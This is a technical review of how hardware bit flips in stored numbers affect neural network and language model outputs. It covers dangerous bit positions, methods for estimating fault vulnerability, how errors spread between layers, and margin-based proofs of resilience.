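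Accuracy can fall quickly when flips hit bits above the safe ones. ViT-L/16, an image classifier built on the transformer design that language models use, has a fault-free accuracy of 80.20%. When Mubarik and colleagues corrupted 1% of its values in float16, accuracy was 80.34% for flips of bit 10, 76.26% for bit 11 and 73.38% for bit 12. BERT, a text classifier, lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy, even when the flips hit bit 14, which doesn't fit their description of the transition as abrupt in every model. These results are averages over test sets, so they may not show changed predictions that cancel out.

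Mubarik and colleagues also held bits permanently at 0 or 1, as a worn-out memory cell might. Holding exponent bits at 0 was typically harmless, but holding them at 1 did far more damage. Reversing one number's sign causes a bounded error, but many wrong signs at once can do harm. Holding the sign bit at 0 made every affected number positive and could raise a language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, more than 1,500-fold.

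Bits rank in a similar order of damage in language models. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes 2,400 trials that each flipped one bit in the stored context of one model. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of a bfloat16 number generally damaged the generated text least, and flipping the top exponent bit damaged it most, with the sign bit in between.

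In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in float16 activations while a model processed its prompt. Without flips, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 84.00% of the yes/no questions in BoolQ. Flipping bit 14 cut this to 62.79%. About 62% of the questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always said yes would do about as well. Flipping other bits gave accuracies from 80.46% to 92.89%. The highest is nearly nine points above the score without flips, which suggests that small differences between these other bits mean little.

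Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. They attribute bfloat16's last place to its large exponent, but float32's exponent is the same size. A likelier reason float32 ranks higher is that a random flip hits its top exponent bit one time in 32, compared with one time in 16 for bfloat16. That advantage may disappear in real hardware, because a float32 number has twice as many bits for a particle to hit.

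Switching to integers can lower a network's accuracy when no errors occur. When Huang and colleagues ran one type of layer in Phi with 8-bit integers, accuracy on BoolQ under injected errors rose from 79.35% to 81.74%, but fault-free accuracy fell from 84.00% to 82.93%. Since nearly all real runs are fault-free, resilience alone would be a poor reason to switch. Many operators use 8-bit integers anyway, to save memory and energy.

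Flipping even the most dangerous bit is often harmless. Ko and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit of bfloat16 values in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Accuracy fell to nearly random in 10 of 100 trials with an average of 1.5 flips per trial, and in one of 100 with an average of 0.15. Both are roughly one collapse for every 15 flips. The count includes only failures across a whole test, so it leaves out flips that spoiled just a few answers.

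### Finding the dangerous bits by binary search

Random injection gives a good estimate of how often errors change the class, but it doesn't produce a list of the bits responsible. Flipping every bit in turn would produce one, but for a single operation in the classifier VGG16 and a single picture, it would take more than 276,525 hours, or about 31 years. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *BinFI*, cut the number of runs by about 80% with a method that relies on the order of the bits.

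BinFI takes one value at a time and lists its 0-bits and its 1-bits separately, because flipping a 0 and flipping a 1 move the value in opposite directions. It flips the bit in the middle of a list and runs the network. If the class changes, BinFI treats all higher bits in the list as dangerous too, without testing them, and searches the lower half. Otherwise it treats all lower bits as harmless and searches the upper half.

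In the wide fixed-point format, which Chen and colleagues used for most of their tests, an activation of 0.75 has 1s in bits 9 and 8 and 0s in the other 29 bits below the sign. Suppose the class changes whenever this activation rises by 100 or more. BinFI first flips bit 16, which adds 64, and the class stays the same. It then tries bits 24, 20, 18 and 17, which add 16,384, 1,024, 256 and 128, and the class changes each time. These five runs place the boundary between bits 16 and 17. A sixth run flips bit 9 to 0 and the class stays the same, so BinFI counts the smaller change from flipping bit 8 as harmless too. Testing every bit below the sign separately would take 31 runs.

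Chen and colleagues checked BinFI against exhaustive injection on eight models, with ten inputs each, though for VGG16 they could check only 100 values per operation. On the four models meant for self-driving cars, BinFI found an average of 99.56% of the dangerous bits, and 99.63% of the bits it flagged were dangerous. Random injection with the same number of runs found about 19% of the dangerous bits. Dangerous bits made up 9.10% of those tested in VGG16 and 18.04% in VGG11, a classifier of traffic signs. These shares come from a number format with far more range than the models need, so they would probably be lower in a narrower format.

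The search depends on monotonicity, the assumption that a larger error in a value causes at least as large an error in the output. Multiplication by a weight, ReLU and max-pooling all satisfy it. It can fail when an error reaches the output by two routes and partly cancels itself. Chen and colleagues give an example in which an error of size x changes the output by

2 × max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

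An error of 2 changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0, while an error of 0.5 changes it by −0.5. BinFI would test the larger error, detect no effect and wrongly classify the smaller one as harmless. Residual networks such as ResNet have these double routes by design, because they add a block's input to its output. Chen and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in practice, because the exceptions mostly involve errors too small to change the predicted class.

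Some normalisation layers make BinFI's flags less reliable. The kind in AlexNet divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activation and its neighbours, so a larger input error can produce a smaller output error. With these layers in place, BinFI still found 98.8% of AlexNet's dangerous bits, but only 76.4% of the bits it flagged were dangerous. Swish, an activation function that dips slightly before it rises, had less effect. In a small network that used it, BinFI found 98.9% of the dangerous bits, and 97.3% of the bits it flagged were dangerous.

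Language models may depart further from the assumption. *ReaLM* found that, in the models' more resilient components, medium-sized errors at a moderate frequency could do severe damage, while occasional large errors and frequent small ones did little. Those experiments compared patterns of many errors, so they don't directly test BinFI's rule for single flips, but they are a reason to check the rule before using it on language models.

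## How errors shrink or grow between layers

A wrong value inside a network must pass through all the remaining layers to change the logits. Some operations erase errors, while others spread them to thousands of new values. Small errors often vanish within a layer or two. Very large ones usually survive, and a normalisation layer that caps them may introduce other errors.

### ReLU, pooling and rounding

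ReLU outputs 0 for any negative sum, so it masks errors in sums that stay negative. It also halves the error when a flipped sign bit turns 600 into −600, because the next layer receives 0, which is off by 600 instead of 1,200. ReLU passes on a large positive error in full.

The zeros that ReLU produces can also hide errors in the next layer's weights. A weight error changes a sum by the error times the activation the weight multiplies, so it has no effect where that activation is zero. The exception is a bit flip that turns the weight into infinity or NaN, since zero times either is NaN.

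Suppose a max-pooling layer picks the largest of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.75. If an error raises 0.4 to 0.6, the output is still 0.75. If an error reduces 0.75 to almost nothing, the output is 0.4, so pooling limits the error to 0.35. But if an error flips the top exponent bit of 0.1 in float16, the output is about 6,550 instead of 0.75.

Rounding erases most errors that are much smaller than one step of the number format, but it enlarges a few. For example, if the correct values are spread evenly between steps, an error of a tenth of a step leaves the rounded result unchanged about nine times in ten and changes it by a whole step the rest of the time. Conversion to 8-bit integers also caps large values.

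### How one wrong value becomes thousands

A convolutional layer with 256 kernels of 3 by 3 uses each input activation in up to 9 × 256 = 2,304 sums. If one activation is wrong, each of those sums changes by the error times a weight. A second such layer spreads the error to 5 by 5 positions in 256 channels, or 6,400 values. With a weight of 0.05, an error of 0.1 changes a sum by only 0.005, which a later operation may well remove, while an error of 49,152 changes it by about 2,460.

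In a fully connected layer, one wrong input feeds into every output. A wrong product inside the last fully connected layer changes only one logit, but nothing after that layer can remove the error.

Residual connections let errors bypass the operations that might have removed them. A residual block computes

y = x + F(x)

where x is the block's input and F stands for its layers. ReLU inside F may keep an error in x out of F(x), but the addition still carries the error into y at full size. Later blocks can make it relatively smaller by adding other values, and they can remove it only by adding something that cancels it.

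Errors can also matter more in some parts of a layer than in others. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) studied feature maps, the grids of activations that single kernels produce. It estimated each map's contribution to wrong outputs by multiplying the map's share of the network's arithmetic by the probability that an error in it causes a misclassification. On average, 30% of the maps accounted for 76% of the wrong outputs. A map can rank high because errors in it are more likely to cause a misclassification or because it takes a lot of arithmetic, and many comparisons between layers have the same ambiguity.

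### Where errors died out in AlexNet

Li and colleagues flipped single bits in the arithmetic of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, using float16, and compared the activations at the end of the last layer bit by bit with those of the fault-free run. They report that pooling or ReLU masked 84.36% of the faults on average, leaving no difference in those activations. About 5.5% of the remaining faults changed the final ranking of the classes, so about 0.9% of all the faults did.

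The results for single layers don't quite fit the average:

| Layer with the fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that reached the last layer | 19.38% | 6.20% | 8.28% | 6.08% | 1.63% |

These rates average 8.3%, which would put the masked share near 92%. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. By either figure, more than four in five faults disappeared completely.

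A fault in layer 1 was about twelve times as likely to reach the end of the network as one in layer 5, because it had more layers to spread through. Yet faults in the first two layers seldom changed the predicted class. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of the wrong values matters more than their number. For example, if 4,096 inputs to a sum are each wrong by 0.001, with random signs, the errors largely cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.064 times a typical weight. If a single input is wrong by 49,152, there are no other errors of that size to cancel it.

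The early layers owed their protection to local response normalisation, which follows each of the first two layers in AlexNet and CaffeNet. In AlexNet's original design, it replaces an activation a with

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squares of a and of the activations at the same position in up to four neighbouring channels. If the neighbours are small, an activation of 200 becomes about 52, the highest value the formula can produce. An activation of 49,152 becomes only 4.5. The same huge value also inflates S for its neighbours and nearly wipes them out, but the damage stops at those four values.

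Li and colleagues injected faults into layer 1 and measured the average distance between the faulty and fault-free activations at every later layer. The distance dropped sharply between layers 1 and 2 in AlexNet and CaffeNet. It stayed roughly flat in NiN and ConvNet, which lack the normalisation used in the first two networks. In NiN and ConvNet, errors were about equally likely to change the predicted class whichever convolutional layer they occurred in. In AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet, errors in the fully connected layers were more likely to change the class than errors in the convolutional layers.

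Many later image networks, including ResNet, use batch normalisation instead of AlexNet's local response normalisation. During inference, batch normalisation scales each channel by constants fixed in training, so the scaling doesn't adjust to an error and can't limit its size. The error tolerance of AlexNet's early layers is therefore a poor guide to these networks.

### One bad value among 4,096

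Transformers use a kind of normalisation that does respond to errors, but it works over a much larger group of values. A transformer represents each token, a piece of text or a patch of a picture, by a vector of numbers, which has 4,096 values in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Each block updates the vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Residual connections add the result of each step to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a method for finding corrupted blocks, describes these connections as the dominant route for information through the model.

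In most current language models, each of the two parts works on a normalised copy of the stream. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm). For a vector with d values, it computes

RMS = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

and divides every value by the result. It then multiplies each value by a constant learned in training, taken as 1 here for simplicity.

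Suppose all 4,096 values are either 1 or −1. The RMS is 1 and normalisation changes nothing. Now a flipped bit turns one value into X:

| X | RMS | X after normalisation | Size of every other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 45 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| 49,152 | 768 | 64.0 | 0.0013 |

RMS normalisation limits a single wrong value X in a vector of 4,096 values to at most √4,096 = 64. But it divides the correct values by the same RMS, so at X = 49,152 they shrink by a factor of 768. The next layer receives a vector of normal overall magnitude, almost all of it from the wrong value. If X is well below 64 before normalisation, the correct values hardly change.

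Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which older models such as GPT-2 use, first subtracts the mean of the vector. In the example, the wrong value raises the mean from about 0 to 12. The correct values end up between −0.014 and −0.017, so even 1 and −1 become almost equal.

Normalisation works on a copy, so the erroneous value of 49,152 stays in the residual stream, and every later block starts from the same faint signal unless an earlier block has cancelled the error. Larger errors can erase the signal completely. A single flip in bfloat16 can produce 2.6 × 10^38, and the square of that number is too large even for float32, the format in which software commonly computes the squares. The RMS then becomes infinite and the normalised vector becomes all zeros.

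The values in real vectors are less even than in this example. *ReaLM* describes them as mostly near zero with a few large outliers, which already dominate the mean and the RMS. An error has to be about as large as those outliers before it changes the other values much. In *ReaLM*'s experiments, normalising such a vector after adding a single large error changed the other values dramatically, as the arithmetic predicts.

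### The fragile parts of a transformer

The normalisation example suggests that errors entering the residual stream directly are the most dangerous. *ReaLM*'s component tests support this. In both OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, the most sensitive components were the last projection in the attention part and the last in the feed-forward part, both of which write to the stream. (A projection multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights.) Errors in the attention scores did less harm, because softmax turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1. A huge wrong score can still give one token all the weight, but the result stays within the range of ordinary values.

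Huang and colleagues also found the last feed-forward projection the most fragile. They injected errors into different components of the final block and tested three models on the yes/no questions of BoolQ:

| Model | Fault-free accuracy | Accuracy with errors in the last feed-forward projection |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 84.00% | 76.78% |
| DeepSeek | 82.13% | 72.13% |
| Gemma | 85.01% | 74.58% |

The most resilient component was the first feed-forward projection. In Phi, it expands the vector from 3,072 values to 16,384, and the last projection reduces it back to 3,072. Huang and colleagues infer that expansion averages errors out and reduction concentrates them.

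This explanation has two problems. Their tool corrupts an activation just after the component has computed it, when the expansion or reduction is already over. *ReaLM* also found the last attention projection highly sensitive, even though it leaves the number of values unchanged. Direct access to the residual stream explains both results better. Gating may also protect the first feed-forward projection. The block multiplies half of the projection's outputs by a function of the other half, so an error in the first half largely disappears where that function is near zero.

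Of the four kinds of component that Chai and colleagues compared in six language models, LayerNorm was the least vulnerable. An error that altered its output changed the model's final output less than about 2% of the time, compared with roughly 3% to 6% for attention and the feed-forward part. This doesn't contradict the account of normalisation, because an error in a normalisation layer's output affects only the copy that one part of the block uses, while *ReaLM* studied errors already present in the vector before normalisation. The most vulnerable component was the output layer, which computes the final scores, at more than 18% in Qwen3-0.6B. The fully connected layers in the older image classifiers were similarly fragile.

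Xue, Liu and colleagues found the feed-forward part of image-classifying transformers much more vulnerable than attention in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023). They attribute this mainly to softmax, but also mention the feed-forward part's large number of operations. But they measured vulnerability as the accuracy regained by protecting one part while errors struck all the others at a fixed rate, so a part with more arithmetic suffers more errors and looks more fragile. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) found almost no difference in the video generator Latte, where quality scores fell by 6.4% for errors in feed-forward weights and 6.3% for errors in attention weights.

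### Early blocks or late ones

Huang and colleagues also compared errors in different blocks, keeping the component and the bit position fixed. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Phi scored 85.20% without errors. It scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with errors in any of its first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with errors in any of the last three. DeepSeek and Gemma showed a similar drop with errors in their last three or four blocks.

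Phi loses 3 to 4 percentage points from errors in the early and middle blocks and about 5 from errors in the last three, so most of the harm doesn't depend on the error being near the end.

Other studies differ on which blocks are most sensitive to errors. *DRIFT* (Wen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which proposes running image generators at lower voltage, found that the first block was clearly the most sensitive in two models.

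| Study | Models | Injected error | Most fragile blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Phi, DeepSeek, Gemma | One flipped bit in an activation | Last three or four |
| *ReaLM* | OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-2-7B | High-bit flips in all components of a block | Earlier ones, by a small margin |
| Chai and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | One flipped bit in a register | First in Llama3.2-3B, scattered in others |
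| Wen and colleagues | DiT-XL, PixArt-alpha | Random flips in matrix products | First |
| *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* | Latte | Two flipped bits in stored weights | None (losses of 4.8% to 7.3%) |

Some of the peaks that Chai and colleagues report may be due to chance. They spread 5,000 injections over each model, or fewer than 180 per block for Llama3.2-3B's 28 blocks, and not all of those altered the block's output. Chance is a less likely explanation for the vulnerability of that model's first block, which stands out at close to 30%.

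Part of the disagreement may come from which tokens the errors affect. Huang and colleagues corrupted only the pass over the last token of the prompt, leaving the stored context of all earlier tokens intact. After an error in an early block, later blocks can still retrieve correct information from that context through attention, but an error in the last few blocks leaves little opportunity for this. In *ReaLM*'s layer tests, errors occurred while the model processed the whole prompt, so an early error could also corrupt the context. No experiment here isolates this effect, and the studies also differ in models and measures. For vision transformers, the recent evidence does not support a rule that the last blocks are the most vulnerable. Xue and colleagues had earlier found less variation between layers in transformer classifiers than in ResNet.

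### Whether later layers correct errors

Huang and colleagues explain their result by "self-correction", in which activation functions and residual connections bring corrupted values back towards normal. Errors in the last blocks, they argue, have too few layers left for this to work. Residual connections seem unlikely to correct errors, since they carry them forward at full size. RMSNorm does limit a large error, but it shrinks the correct values too. Any correction also appears small, because accuracy was only one or two points higher with errors in the early blocks than with errors in the last three.

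An independent study gives some support to the idea for small errors. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring blocks add to the residual stream in models running without faults. In five of seven model families, each block partly reversed the contribution of the one before it, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. To test for cause and effect, they scaled one block's contribution up or down before it reached the next block, and the next block's opposition changed almost in proportion. In Llama 3.1 8B, blocks pushed back at least slightly against small changes in about 3,000 of 4,096 independent directions.

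However, this mechanism cannot explain Huang and colleagues' result in Phi, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in two model families, Phi and GPT-2. It also weakened once they amplified a contribution to more than twice its normal size, whereas flipping the top exponent bit in float16 can multiply a value by 65,536. Training may have taught these models to revise their intermediate results, but that is no reason to expect them to undo hardware errors this large.

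Diffusion image generators have a more plausible way to recover from errors. They start from random noise and run the same network many times, removing a little noise at each step, so later steps can remove an error in the unfinished picture as if it were noise. When Wen and colleagues injected errors at an intermediate step, the value of a pixel they tracked jumped away from its fault-free course, then began to return. Small errors often disappeared by the last step, but larger ones could leave visible flaws in the finished picture.

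## The margin a prediction can lose before its class changes

An error that reaches the logits changes the predicted class only if another class's logit overtakes the winner's. The fault-free run shows how far ahead the winner is, so engineers can work out how large an error can be without changing the prediction. The calculation is simple and exact for an error just before the last layer. Errors in earlier layers require a search through the rest of the network, or a proof that covers many cases at once.

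### The condition

Let z_i be the logit of class i in the fault-free run, and let d_i be the amount by which an error shifts it. The winning class c loses to class j when z_j + d_j is greater than z_c + d_c, which means

d_j − d_c > z_c − z_j

The right-hand side is c's lead over j. If the two sides are equal, the classes tie and the software's tie-breaking rule decides.

A rougher test needs only a limit on the size of the shifts. Suppose no logit moves by more than D in either direction. In the worst case the winner falls by D and the runner-up rises by D, which closes a gap of 2D. The class is therefore safe whenever

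D < margin / 2

Many errors fail this test and still leave the class unchanged. For instance, an error that shifts only one logit has to shift it by at least the whole margin to change the class.

### A worked example

Suppose a network's logits for a picture are 4.0 for car, 2.5 for truck and 0.5 for bicycle, so the margin is 1.5. One activation feeds into these logits with weights of 0.2, 0.8 and −0.1. If an error changes the activation by δ, the logits shift by 0.2δ, 0.8δ and −0.1δ.

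Truck overtakes car when 0.8δ − 0.2δ > 1.5, so δ must be above 2.5. Bicycle overtakes car when −0.1δ − 0.2δ > 3.5, so δ must be below about −11.7. The prediction holds for any error between these limits:

| Error δ | Car | Truck | Bicycle | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1.6 | −7.1 | 1.7 | Bicycle |
| −11 | 1.8 | −6.3 | 1.6 | Car |
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Car |
| +2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 | Car |
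| +3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.2 | Truck |

The half-margin test would guarantee the class only for errors smaller than about 0.94, because 0.8 × 0.94 is already half of 1.5.

Suppose the activation is 0.75, stored in float16. Fifteen of the 16 possible bit flips change it by between −1.5 and +0.75, well within the limits. Flipping bit 14 adds about 49,151, which raises the car score to roughly 9,800 and the truck score to roughly 39,300, so it is the only one of the 16 flips that changes the class.

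In the 8-bit integer format with steps of 1/32, the largest upward flip adds 2 to the activation, which leaves the car logit at 4.4 and the truck logit at 4.1. None of the eight flips changes the class. Now suppose the next picture produces the same activation but a truck logit of 3.0, which cuts the margin to 1.0. An upward error of only 1.67 is then enough for truck to overtake car. The same flip of 2 gives 4.4 for car and 4.6 for truck, so the network predicts a truck. Flipping the sign bit moves the activation twice as far, by −4, but the prediction is still car because a downward error lowers the truck logit more than the car logit.

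Whether a flipped bit changes the predicted class depends on the bit, where it is in the network, and the input. Even the lowest mantissa bit of the float16 activation, which moves it by 0.0005, can change the class if car leads truck by less than 0.0003. Flipping the top exponent bit causes a huge error, but if the weights for car and truck were swapped, that error would raise car's score the most and the prediction would stay the same. A list of dangerous bits is therefore reliable only for the pictures used to make it.

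When a bit flips in a stored weight, the resulting change in the logit also depends on the input, because the activation multiplies the error in the weight. If a flip adds 3 to truck's weight, it adds 2.25 to truck's logit when the activation is 0.75, which is enough to overcome a margin of 1.5. When the activation is 0.4, it adds only 1.2.

### The gap between the top two classes

If the margin matters this much, random errors should change the predicted class more often for pictures with a narrow margin. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience* on seven ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, MobileNet and ResNet50. They used only pictures that the network had classified correctly and made 1,000 injections per picture, 184 million in all. Each injection flipped one random bit of one random activation.

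The networks stored their activations as 8-bit integers, which probably makes the margin more important. Flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point number can cause an error larger than almost any margin, whereas flipping a bit in an 8-bit integer often causes an error about as large as the margin.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the lead as the difference between the two highest softmax probabilities. For 1,000 randomly chosen pictures on AlexNet, the Spearman correlation between this gap and the number of injections that changed the class was −0.93. A correlation of −1 would mean that ordering the pictures from widest to narrowest gap also ordered them from fewest to most class changes. The top probability alone had a correlation of −0.87 with that number. It is a cruder guide because when the top probability is 50%, the runner-up could be at 49% or at 5%.

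The correlation is strong, but both figures are for AlexNet alone. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show how large the gap must be for a prediction to be safe. Some of the remaining scatter must be due to chance. If each injection has a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing a picture's class, 1,000 injections will change it about ten times, give or take three.

The probability gap also differs from the margin in logits. A margin of 1.5 makes the winner about 4.5 times as probable as the runner-up. If those two classes share all the probability, they have 82% and 18%, a gap of 64 points. If the other 998 ImageNet classes take 90% of it, the top two have 8.2% and 1.8%, a gap of about 6 points. In the second case, dozens of other classes must be not far behind, and an error could push any of them ahead, so the smaller gap may correctly indicate a greater risk of a changed prediction.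 Mahmoud and colleagues use the probability gap to choose which pictures to run a second time.

### Learning from errors that leave the class unchanged

Counting class changes gets little information from most runs of an injection experiment. If 99 errors in 100 leave the class unchanged, an experimenter needs thousands of runs to tell whether one part of the network is twice as fragile as another. In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a measure called ΔLoss that gets information from every run, and tested it at length in the 2021 paper.

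Cross-entropy loss, which developers normally use in training, can also measure the effect of a hardware error. For one picture, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose the picture shows a car, and the fault-free run gives car 83%, truck 11% and bicycle 6%. The loss is −ln 0.83, or 0.19. If an error swaps the probabilities of car and truck, the predicted class changes and the loss rises by 2.02. If another error lowers car to 58% and raises truck to 36%, the class stays the same. A count of class changes would not include this error, but the loss rises by 0.36.

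ΔLoss is the average size of this change over N injections:

ΔLoss = (1/N) × sum of |L₀ − L_i|

Here L₀ is the loss in the fault-free run and L_i the loss in the run with error i.

Mahmoud and colleagues used ΔLoss to rank feature maps from most to least vulnerable. For reference, they also ranked the maps by class changes after 12,288 injections into each one, 855 million in total. They then looked for the fewest injections that would give a result within 1% of the reference. Counting class changes took an average of 2,382 injections per map, about 3.2 times as many as the 738 that ΔLoss took. The reduction was 9.4-fold in ResNet50, from 3,584 injections to 384, but only 1.3-fold in ShuffleNet. For VGG19 they had to relax the target to 2.5%.

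ΔLoss ranks feature maps but cannot estimate how often errors change the class. It also counts improvements as damage. If an error raises the probability of "car" from 83% to 95%, the loss changes by 0.14 even though car's lead has grown. The ranking seems to work because errors in the feature maps that disturb the output most also tend to change the class.

### The smallest error that changes the class

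The last-layer weights don't give the shifts in the logits when the error is in an earlier layer, but if the error is very small, the slopes of the logits can be used instead. If logit i changes by g_i for each unit of change in an activation, then an error δ shifts it by about g_i × δ, and the condition is the same as before. A larger error may change the slopes themselves, either by pushing a negative sum above zero, so that ReLU starts to pass it on, or by changing which value a pooling layer selects. *HarDNN* examined six shortcuts for ranking feature maps without injections, including the average slope and simpler measures such as the largest activation in each map. Mahmoud and colleagues report that none was accurate enough compared with injection.

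*DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) instead searches for the limits beyond which an error in a neuron changes the predicted class. In an example with a tiny two-class network, the paper traces an error from one neuron to the output and solves for the value at which the second class overtakes the first. That value is −5.39, so any error below it changes the class and no error above it does, however large.

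For a full-size network, DeepVigor first adds a large test error, plus or minus 10,000, to one neuron's output. It then calculates the slope of a score that reflects the predicted class's lead over the other classes. If the slope is zero for more than 98% of the pictures, it skips the neuron. Otherwise it searches in each direction for the smallest error that changes the class, running the rest of the network at each step. This took an average of 9.1 runs per neuron, compared with 32 for flipping each bit of a float32 value.

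Each picture has its own limits, so DeepVigor combines the limits from the whole training set into three zones. In the worked example, the first picture keeps its class for upward errors up to 2.5, and the second for upward errors up to 1.67. Upward errors below 1.67 change neither prediction, those above 2.5 change both, and those in between change only the second. The 8-bit flip that adds 2 falls in the middle zone.

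Ahmadilivani and colleagues checked the zones by flipping random bits in six small networks, on test pictures that the search had not used. In every layer, at least 99.95% of the errors that DeepVigor classed as harmless left the prediction unchanged, and at least 99.91% of those it classed as harmful changed it. These scores exclude the middle zone by definition. Errors may also be easier to class in float32 than in integers, because most float32 flips cause either a tiny error or an enormous one, and few come close to a limit.

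This is strong statistical evidence but not a guarantee, even for the training pictures. Like BinFI, the search relies on monotonicity, which doesn't always hold. A neuron that DeepVigor skips may still matter for up to one picture in fifty.

### Faster estimates for larger networks

Its successor, *DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024), covers weights as well as activations and needs far fewer runs. It tests only errors whose sizes are powers of two, from 1/1,024 to 1,024, both positive and negative. It ignores smaller errors and assumes that larger ones always change the class. In the worked example, this search would find that an error of 2 is harmless and one of 4 is not, without locating the limit at 2.5. To estimate the probability that a random flip changes the class, DeepVigor+ calculates the share of all possible single flips that would cause an error beyond the limits.

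For a wrong weight in a convolutional layer, DeepVigor+ adds the same value to every position in the feature map. The true error varies between positions because the wrong weight is multiplied by a different activation at each one. With this simplification, analysing the filters of six image classifiers took between 1,756 and 34,350 times fewer runs than flipping every bit of every weight. By also sampling the channels and neurons, DeepVigor+ analysed ResNet-34 in 46 minutes on one GPU, compared with 18.5 days for the complete analysis.

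The estimates for single channels differed from the results of exhaustive injection by an average of 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points. Ahmadilivani and colleagues consider anything below one point acceptable. But their estimates for whole networks are also small, from 1.19% for VGG-16 to 2.76% for MobileNetV2. The typical error for a single VGG-16 channel, 0.94 points, is nearly as large as the estimate for the whole network. Some of these errors may cancel out when averaged over many channels, but the assumption that every large error is harmful can only raise the estimate. The method looks better suited to comparing layers than to certifying a failure rate.

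The estimates hardly depended on which pictures Ahmadilivani and colleagues used. Varying the number of pictures from 20 to 200 changed a network's result by less than 0.05 percentage points. This is compatible with the importance of the input, since an average over many pictures can be stable even if some of them tolerate almost any error and others almost none.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* takes a more theoretical route. It derives the average squared error in a network's outputs when random bits flip in its stored parameters, based on features such as the number format, the number of inputs to each neuron and the depth of the network. To say anything about the class, this drift has to be compared with the margin. If E is the average squared change in the winner's lead over a rival, then the share of flips that change this lead by m or more is at most

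E / m²

For the 8-bit activation in the worked example, the average squared change in car's lead over truck is 0.96. With a lead of 1.5, the formula gives an upper limit of 43% on the share of flips that change the class to truck, although none does. In float16 the formula is useless, because the one enormous error pushes the limit far above 100%. Average drift can show which design's outputs change less, but a few extreme flips can dominate the average.

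### Proofs that cover every flip

A proof can rule out class changes for a whole set of inputs and errors, including cases that nobody has tested. One kind uses the half-margin test directly. Suppose the layers after an error can enlarge it at most L times. Then an error of size ε shifts no logit by more than L × ε, and the class is safe if

ε < margin / (2L)

With a margin of 1.5 and L = 10, the prediction tolerates any error below 0.075. The factor L is called a Lipschitz constant. If it holds for all inputs, the guarantee covers every picture with a margin of at least 1.5. Researchers mostly use such bounds to certify that small changes to a picture cannot change its class, but the same reasoning applies to an error inside the network. Because L has to cover the worst case, the prediction may tolerate much larger errors than the bound guarantees.

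These proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while a chip rounds nearly every result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that deals with bit flips directly. It is meant for attacks such as Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly reads rows of memory until bits flip in neighbouring rows. Given a network with integer weights, a region of inputs and a class, BFAVerifier tries to prove that the network will predict that class for every input in the region, whichever weight or bias the attacker corrupts. The attacker may flip up to a chosen number of bits, all in one parameter.

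Testing each possibility separately would be slow. An 8-bit weight has eight possible single-bit flips and 162 combinations of up to four flips. BFAVerifier therefore replaces the weight with a range that includes all its corrupted values and calculates how high or low each logit could go.

In the worked example, one calculation can cover many flips and pictures. Suppose truck's weight is an 8-bit number between −2 and 2. Across a small region of similar pictures, the activation it multiplies lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and nothing else changes. The other terms in truck's logit add up to 1.9, so no flip in the weight can raise the logit above 1.9 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.5. Car's logit never falls below 3.99, so no flip in that weight can put truck ahead of car for any picture in the region.

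In a deep network, these ranges widen from layer to layer and may overlap even when no flip can change the class. When they overlap, BFAVerifier splits the weight's range into smaller pieces and tries again. For the parameters it still cannot clear, it writes the question as an optimisation problem with exact constraints and passes it to a solver. The solver finds a flip and an input that change the class, shows that none exist, or runs out of time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the network's size.

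They tested six small networks that read handwritten digits, on 20 pictures each. With 8-bit weights, one flipped bit and no variation in the pictures, BFAVerifier settled every case:

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Parameters cleared by the range method | Pictures with no class-changing flip | Pictures with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 99.7% | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 99.9% | 11 | 9 |
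| 3 × 50 | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 99.2% | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 99.9% | 0 | 20 |

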